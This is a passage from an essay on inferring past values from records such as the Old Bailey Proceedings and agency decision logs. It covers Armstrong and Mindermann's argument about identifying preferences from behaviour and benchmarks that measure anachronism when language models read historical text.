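The mix of cases also changed as magistrates took over many minor crimes. Suppose that in the early period of the invented example, all non-violent trials were for street theft, and injury words made up 40% of their testimony. If frauds with no injury words later made up half of the testimony, the share would fall to 20%, even though witnesses described each crime as before. Guilty pleas cause a similar problem because they leave little testimony to count, and Hitchcock and Turkel argue that plea bargaining was common in the nineteenth century. Hitchcock adds that a trial in 1913 was no longer the same as a trial in 1674, because police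 and lawyers had often settled the matter elsewhere.

Klingenstein and colleagues tried to separate the effects of bureaucratic change from wider cultural change. The steadiness of the trend also supports their case, since a single statute or strict editor should have produced a sudden jump. But lawyers, policing and summary justice spread gradually, as attitudes do, so they could also have produced a steady trend. Calculations on the printed words also cannot recover what reporters left out. Mackenzie, Sainudin and colleagues (2015), in *A nonparametric view of the civilizing process in London's Old Bailey*, built different statistical models because they worried that researchers would overlook how historical accidents had shaped such data. Independent accounts of the same trials would be a stronger check. Shoemaker compared thirty trials with other accounts, but concentrated on the decades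 before 1778, before the change began.

Even if norms did change, most people may not have changed their minds. DeDeo's explanation is that the court could observe its past practice, partly through these reports, and kept refining it. *Asymmetries in punishment propensity may drive the civilizing process* (Strimling, Eriksson and de Barra, 2018) proposes that a norm can become stricter if people who want it stricter are more willing to punish than people who want it looser. If so, a determined minority could have changed the courts' practice.

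A decline in tolerance for violence remains a plausible reading of the trials, largely because historians know a lot about nineteenth-century England from other sources. Someone with only the word counts could tell that the wording of two kinds of report had grown more different, but would have to guess why.

### The same decisions from opposite goals

DeDeo's essay opens with John Randal, whom the court tried in September 1674 for stealing silver plate and killing his housekeeper. DeDeo thinks it seemed natural at the time to try the two crimes together because people valued property at least as much as human happiness. Another possible explanation is that the court found it convenient to hold a single trial. The entry fits both explanations, and more entries like it would not show which is right.

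Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each possible action a score, which represents what the agent wants. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which is what the agent does in each situation, and has to infer both p and R from it.

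Take an official who pays claims with a confirmed address and refuses the others. The table gives two explanations.

| | Confirmed address | Unconfirmed address |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of an official who wants correct decisions | Pay +1, refuse −1 | Pay −1, refuse +1 |
| A competent planner picks the highest score | Pay | Refuse |
| Scores of an official who wants wrong decisions | Pay −1, refuse +1 | Pay +1, refuse −1 |
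| A perverse planner picks the lowest score | Pay | Refuse |

The second official wants to do harm but is so perfectly incompetent that every attempt fails. This is absurd, but the decisions are identical. The trick works for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as one that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving it the opposite goals then cancels out the reversal:

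(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

More decisions don't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Scientists usually reject a strange explanation when a simpler one fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goals. The perverse explanation needs the same program as the sensible one plus two minus signs, so it is hardly any longer. Other explanations may be shorter than both, such as an agent that wants nothing and simply behaves as observed, which takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. A realistic account would also need a detailed list of human biases. For example, people will pay a different amount for something if they have just seen an irrelevant number, and the shift seems to be larger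 for chocolate than for wine.

The proof has limits because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are always longer. They also don't conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, but they must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, such as that most people are roughly competent at getting what they want.

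Seeing how the agent reached a decision can help a reader infer its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has an excellent hand, but Bob is betting as though his is better. She calls, matching his bet. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win it, and in this hand those goals are exact opposites. Suppose Alice is a program that an observer can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions call, but the steps show which goal she had. This works only if a variable called "cards" refers to the cards, so a reader who has the reasoning still needs to know what its words mean.

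### Whether old moral words keep their meaning

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that people could lose the meaning of moral words without noticing. *After Virtue* (1981) opens with an imaginary catastrophe. The public blames scientists for a series of disasters, mobs destroy laboratories and books, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from what is left: half-chapters, single pages, and instruments that nobody can use. Adults argue about relativity, and children memorize the surviving parts of the periodic table. But the contexts needed to make sense of these fragments "have been lost, perhaps irretrievably" (quoted in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*). In the paraphrase given in Malik's *The unravelling of morality* (2014), the worst part is that nobody understands that they don't understand.

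MacIntyre believed that this had actually happened to morality. Words such as "good" once depended on shared practices and a shared idea of what human life was for. People kept the words after they had lost those practices and that idea, and now mostly use them to express preferences. On this view, a reviewer in 2050 might read "Refusal is proportionate", use "proportionate" fluently in the report, and never discover that the practice that gave it meaning had disappeared.

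The main objection is that MacIntyre's argument needs a past in which moral language worked, and critics doubt that it was ever so orderly. Peter Sedgwick complained in 1982 that MacIntyre populated his argument with "moral silhouettes", figures from past centuries with only a few possible poses. Real people in those centuries argued about morals too. A word that has left one practice may also have joined another and taken on a different but coherent sense. If courts in 2050 use "proportionate" every day, the reviewer's word is still in use, and the task is to learn an older usage. MacIntyre must have thought this possible, because in much of his book he tries to reconstruct the contexts that he says we have lost.

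The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued, by contrast, that total loss of this kind makes no sense. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considers someone trying to understand a completely unknown language. To work out what a speaker's sentence means, the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, but the sentences are the main evidence for those beliefs. The interpreter can break this circle only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

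*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) describes a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls are different kinds of two-masted boat. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that they use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can reach that conclusion only because you agree about nearly everything else, including that a boat is passing. Davidson concludes that disagreement is intelligible only against a background of agreement, and he later extended the argument to values. If he is right, a reader could never recognise an era whose values were wholly alien, because nothing would identify them as values.

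This is the same kind of puzzle as Armstrong and Mindermann's, with belief and meaning as the two unknowns. Charity is the sort of assumption they say an observer has to bring. The usual objection is that charity can erase real differences. A reader, human or machine, who looks for as much agreement as possible will mistake a judge of 1780 for a modern liberal. The philosopher Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that interpreters should make a weaker assumption, that other people's beliefs and wishes are connected in ways we could follow. On that assumption, it is better to attribute an understandable error to someone than a truth they had no way of knowing.

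Grandy's version works better on old law. William Blackstone, the English legal writer, argued in 1769 that it was reasonable to execute a person for secretly taking a handkerchief from someone's pocket, although people who stole more valuable goods could receive lighter sentences. His reason was that the law should be harshest on crimes that are easy to commit and hard to guard against. A reader who insisted on agreeing with him might decide that he meant something else by "reasonable", and one who knew only the penalties might conclude that the English thought handkerchiefs precious. Most people now reject Blackstone's conclusion, but they can follow his argument and see that he was concerned with deterrence.

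### What to log besides the decision

Blackstone's reason reveals more about his values than any number of executions would. The *Proceedings* seldom include the judge's summing-up or any explanation of how the jury reached its verdict, so they rarely show the reasons behind a decision. The benefits agency should therefore store its reasons for individual decisions as well as for its rules.

The rejected options in a record like Chernov's decision artifact are also useful if the agency records what it believed about them at the time. Suppose a home visit costing 90 would have settled whether the claimant in HS-2207731 lived at the address. Suppose also that staff believed one such refusal in five was wrong, and that a wrong refusal cost a family 600. The expected loss from refusing without a visit was 600 ÷ 5 = 120. If the agency understood this and still declined to pay for the visit, it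 was valuing each unit of the family's loss at less than 75% (90 ÷ 120) of a unit of its own money. But if staff believed only one refusal in fifty was wrong, the expected loss was 12, and an agency that cared equally about both would also have skipped the visit. The refusal looks the same in either case, so the reviewer needs a record of the rejected visit, its price and the estimated error rate.

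The reviewer can check the agency's stated reasons against its spending. If an agency claimed to put fairness first but never paid for a visit in a doubtful case, the reviewer would have reason to be suspicious.

No era has only one set of values, and disputes reveal the differences in a way that reasons and prices can't. If a supervisor thought the refusal was cruel and a manager overruled her, the reviewer can see both that people in 2035 already recognised the objection and which consideration won. Overturned refusals belong in the file for the same reason, and leaving them out would repeat the City's suppression of acquittals in 1792.

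Appeals are useful because they show how the agency responded to its errors. Suppose a tribunal finds that the address was valid, and the agency pays the arrears, apologises and repairs `lantern`. That fits an agency that wanted to pay valid claims and had made a mistake. If it paid only the claimant who appealed and left the fault in place, it may have found the fault convenient. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to these reactions too, since they are also behaviour. The reviewer therefore has to add an assumption, such as that organisations usually try to undo results they regard as errors, and should state it in the report so that later readers can disagree.

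Printers of the *Proceedings* often cut defendants' words severely, which makes it harder to know what the defendants thought was fair. Similarly, the agency's files will mostly reveal what the agency cared about. Claimants' original letters and grounds of appeal would let the reviewer hear from people in 2035 who thought the refusal was wrong when they received it.

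## Language models as readers of old records

A reviewer who has to examine millions of the agency's entries in 2050 will probably use a language model to read most of them. If that model has absorbed the norms of 2050, it may mistake a skipped human check for misconduct, as a person might. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) warn that a present-day model may bring modern knowledge, assumptions, styles or norms into a period where they don't belong, however carefully someone prompts it. Researchers have since begun to measure how often this happens.

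### How Chronologic tests a model

Nobody today can be certain how an American fashion writer of the 1870s would have answered a question, so in *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took nearly all the correct answers for their benchmark from old texts. The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. They avoided famous works, which models might have memorised. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to fill in missing names from 16 of the books, and all 240 attempts failed.

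About 41% of the questions ask a model to complete a passage, 32% to write a passage or a line of dialogue, and 27% to supply a fact, draw an inference or recognise that the answer was unknown at the time. One question of the last kind asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna according to a 1924 radio handbook. The right answer is "insufficient information", because the antenna didn't exist until the 1940s.

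Each question describes its setting. One is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one that the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers, or distractors, is a genuine old view that Basu would not have expressed, taken from an 1882 British government report that credited Macaulay. People or language models wrote other distractors, some of which reverse the correct answer.

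Underwood and colleagues score models in two ways. For open-weight models, they can calculate how probable the model makes each prepared answer, and count the most probable one as its choice. They also let models write their own answers. On 520 simpler questions, another model compares the new answer with a true one, without being told which is which, and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions earn partial credit:

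1. A judge model compares the prepared answers in pairs and picks the one that fits the setting better.
2. A formula like the one behind chess ratings turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each answer. The chance that answer a beats answer b is 1 / (1 + e^(θb − θa)).
3. The judge compares the new answer with each prepared one, which gives it a strength as well.
4. The researchers convert the gap between the new answer and the average true answer into a score from 0 to 1. An answer with no gap gets 0.9.

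To set this scale, they took questions with several true answers and scored one of those answers against the others, as though a model had written it. This showed how much true answers vary.

One question is whether a US Army engineer in 1861 expected rifled guns to replace the large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. GPT-4o replied that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The true answers averaged 2.87 in strength and GPT-4o's averaged −1.65, so it scored only 0.159. The judge gave no reason, but its instructions for this question warned against being surer that rifled guns would win than an engineer in 1861 could have been.

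### Recognising an answer and writing one

The table shows scores out of 100. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the model Talkie-1930 only on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Model and task | Completing passages | Writing passages | Facts and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the most probable prepared answer** | | | |
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie, trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
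| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| **Writing its own answer** | | | |
| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie-1930 did best when the test measured probabilities. Models trained mainly on modern text could do worse than random guessing on the longer answers, because they assigned higher probability to modern wording than to the genuine wording. But when the models had to write, the recent commercial ones did much better than Talkie-1930.

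Even their best score for writing passages was well below 90, the score a typical genuine answer receives. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever seems old-fashioned, adding "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and portraying women as too pious. Modern wording can also change the meaning slightly. A medical textbook of 1888 called the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, while a present-day model called it "the primary driver", which leaves room for other causes.

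The reasoning models were better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. When Underwood and colleagues showed them their own weak answers beside the genuine ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. This is encouraging for a reviewer, who needs a model mainly to read records, but the reviewer's task is closer to the harder one. A reviewer in 2050 won't have the correct interpretation of `04` to put beside a wrong one, so the model will have to write an interpretation itself.

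When the researchers shuffled the descriptions of the setting so that GPT-5.4 received the wrong one for each question, its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. A reviewer who gave a model the wrong year's rulebook could expect a similar problem.

These scores come from other models' judgments. Six people also judged 90 pairs of answers, chosen to include many close cases. They agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the scoring system 69% of the time. The system was therefore about as reliable as another person, but neither was very reliable on close cases.

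### Weather reports across five centuries

Errors are easier to measure when the answer is a number. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 quotations about the weather from German archives, dated between 1500 and 2000. Climate historians had rated each month from −3 for very cold to +3 for very warm, compared with what was normal at that place and time. The models had to estimate the rating from the quotation.

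The table shows the average error for three of the models. A positive number means that the model's estimate was too warm.

| Date of quotation | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 1700–1799 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| 1900–1949 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | +0.81 | +0.21 | −0.52 |

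All six models' estimates were too cold for the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, and most models' estimates were too warm for later ones. The error shifted toward warmth by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, depending on the model. The date explained only 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors, but all six models showed this shift.

Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models apply a present-day expectation of a warm world. To test this, they removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations, and the trend barely changed in the four models they tried. They conclude that the models weren't simply adjusting to dates in the text.

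The evidence for this cause is weaker than that for the trend. A fixed expectation of warmth should push the estimates for every century in the same direction, so something else in the quotations must vary with their age. The quotations no longer had dates but kept their old spellings, which could have revealed roughly when they were written. Creanga and Dinu also acknowledge that people in 1550 and 1950 may have meant different things by a severe frost or a mild winter.

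Gemini's estimates for the twentieth century and those from a simple word-counting program both had a correlation of 0.32 with the historians' ratings. But Gemini's average error was 1.72 points, against 0.90 for the program. Checking only the correlation, as is common, would have missed much of this problem. Showing Gemini three similar quotations with their correct ratings reduced its average error to 1.44 points.

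### What a model trained on old text gains and loses

One remedy is to use a model trained without modern text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. They asked it to define nine words whose meanings had changed during industrialisation. Its definition of "coach" was a covered vehicle drawn by two horses, not a railway carriage. Its definition of "matches" was the act of matching, with no mention of the kind that light fires.

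These definitions recover older senses that a modern reader might overlook, but they don't show what a word meant in 1913. By then, for example, people had been lighting fires with matches for decades. TypewriterLM learned from two centuries of text at once, so it may produce a sense from any part of that period. Luo and colleagues call the exercise preliminary.

Restricting a model to old text also makes it much less capable. TypewriterLM answered 43% of easy school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77%. On a test of common sense about everyday situations, the scores were 36% and 66%. Part of that gap comes from the test's modern English. After Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM scored 40% and Qwen 54%. TypewriterLM also did poorly on history. Even its best version gave the right year and another correct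 detail for only 6% of the pre-1913 events it was asked about.

The model also learned from text written after its own period. It gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced the probable source to a series of reports that began in 1882. Their filter had used the series' start date, so it let later volumes through.

### "Computer" in the 1870s

Suppose an observatory's report from 1870 contains the sentence "The computer has been slower than usual this month." In 1870 a computer was a person who did calculations, so the sentence is a complaint about an employee. A reader who thought it meant a machine would not notice the mistake, because the sentence makes sense that way too.

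*TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) compares how two models continued text about a computer. GPT-5.1 wrote "running much more slowly than usual today", which refers to a machine. The paper's own model, trained only on text from 1800 to 1875, wrote that "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied" and infiltrated with pus.

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that the period model moved from computing to statistics, then to statistics about death, and finally to diseased lungs. A simpler explanation is that the model was small, had about 10,000 medical books in its training data, and drifted off topic. Either way, it did not produce the meaning intended in the observatory's report. GPT-5.1 would probably have interpreted the sentence correctly if given the date and setting, because modern books explain what computers used to be.

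Other tests have found similar errors in modern models. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a modern model on the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*. For a heading about the right-hand side, the model listed words for manual skill. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful language over time, warns that models tend to treat words that are now purely offensive as if they had always been insults. A reviewer's model could therefore find contempt in an official's note where nobody in the office would have seen any.

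The best remedy may be to give a capable model the information it needs. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests historical consistency in pictures. On 84 difficult pairs, a note naming the relevant object and the period when people invented or adopted it raised GPT-4o's score from 11% to 93%. The note didn't help two weaker models. It supplies much of the answer, but a good glossary kept with a decision log would do the same.

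### From a century of prose to fifteen years of logs

The gap between 2035 and 2050 is much shorter than the ones in these studies. At the same rate, Gemini's error over the weather would grow by only 0.05 points in fifteen years. A reader in 2050 will also have far more text from 2035 than Luo and colleagues had from before 1913, and probably a much better model. GPT-4o scored 26 for writing passages in Chronologic, and GPT-5.6 scored 72 about two years later.

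A short gap is harder to notice, however. Chronologic includes a program that estimates when someone wrote a passage, and its typical error on a single genuine passage is about 17 years. A reviewer could not rely on such a program to tell the language of 2035 from that of 2050.

More public text also may not help with private meanings. Chronologic draws mostly on published writing, whose authors wanted strangers to understand them. A model could read every newspaper from 2035 and still not know what the agency meant by "declined". (None of these studies tested logs that a machine wrote, and drift in the language of reasoning traces is a further difficulty.)

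If someone has preserved a general-purpose model released in 2035, the reviewer could use it as a period model and compare its interpretation with that of a newer model. This might give the reviewer an advantage over historians, because the preserved model would have learned from the full range of text then available and would not have TypewriterLM's shortage of training data.

### Checking readings against living authors

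A person familiar with the period cannot reliably tell its writing from a model's imitation. Grigorian and Yaghoobian asked two English scholars to separate genuine Victorian passages from ones their model had written. Each scholar mistook four or five of the ten genuine passages for machine text. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s.

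For recent records, reviewers can ask the people who made them. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers said they had expressed in their texts with the labels outside readers gave. Neither people nor models reliably matched the writers' own labels, though people did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. *What Were You Thinking?* (2025), which is closer to the case of decision logs, used a model to infer why programmers had reorganised their code. Only 53% of the model's explanations exactly matched those in an earlier study. Many of the others added plausible detail, which only the programmers could have confirmed.

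Reviewers could run a test over a fifteen-year gap now. They would need an office that still has its case entries from 2011 and some of the staff who wrote them. A second set could come from the AI agents of 2026, with answers from the people who wrote their instructions and tool codes. The test might work like this:

1. The authors say what each entry meant and whether the decision followed the rules of its time. They answer before seeing the model's interpretation, and may say that they don't remember.
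2. The model interprets each entry, first alone, then with its date, and finally with the old rules and a glossary. It also says how confident it is, and may answer "insufficient information".
3. For some entries, the testers supply the wrong year's rules to see whether the model objects.
4. Where two colleagues know the same entry, the testers score one against the other. This shows how much disagreement is normal among people who were there.

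The testers should count errors in each direction, because an overall score can hide a bias towards present-day rules. Suppose the authors say that 250 entries followed the rules and 50 broke them. The model wrongly flags 30 of the 250 as breaches and misses two of the 50. Its overall score is 89% (268 of 300), but 30 of its 32 errors are false reports of a breach. At the same rate, a million similar entries would produce 100,000 false reports.

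The model's stated confidence also needs checking. If only 70% of the interpretations it gives with 90% confidence match the authors' answers, the reviewer should not use its stated confidence to decide which entries a human doesn't need to read.

Authors forget, and some will describe an old decision more kindly than it deserves. The testers should question them before anyone has complained about the decision, and compare their answers with emails and manuals from the time.

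The benefits agency could collect such answers in 2035 and keep them sealed with the entries. Underwood and colleagues think it is too late to build a truly secret test from published historical texts, because models may already have trained on them. The agency's entries are private, so a reviewer in 2050 could test a new model on them before trusting it with the rest of the log.
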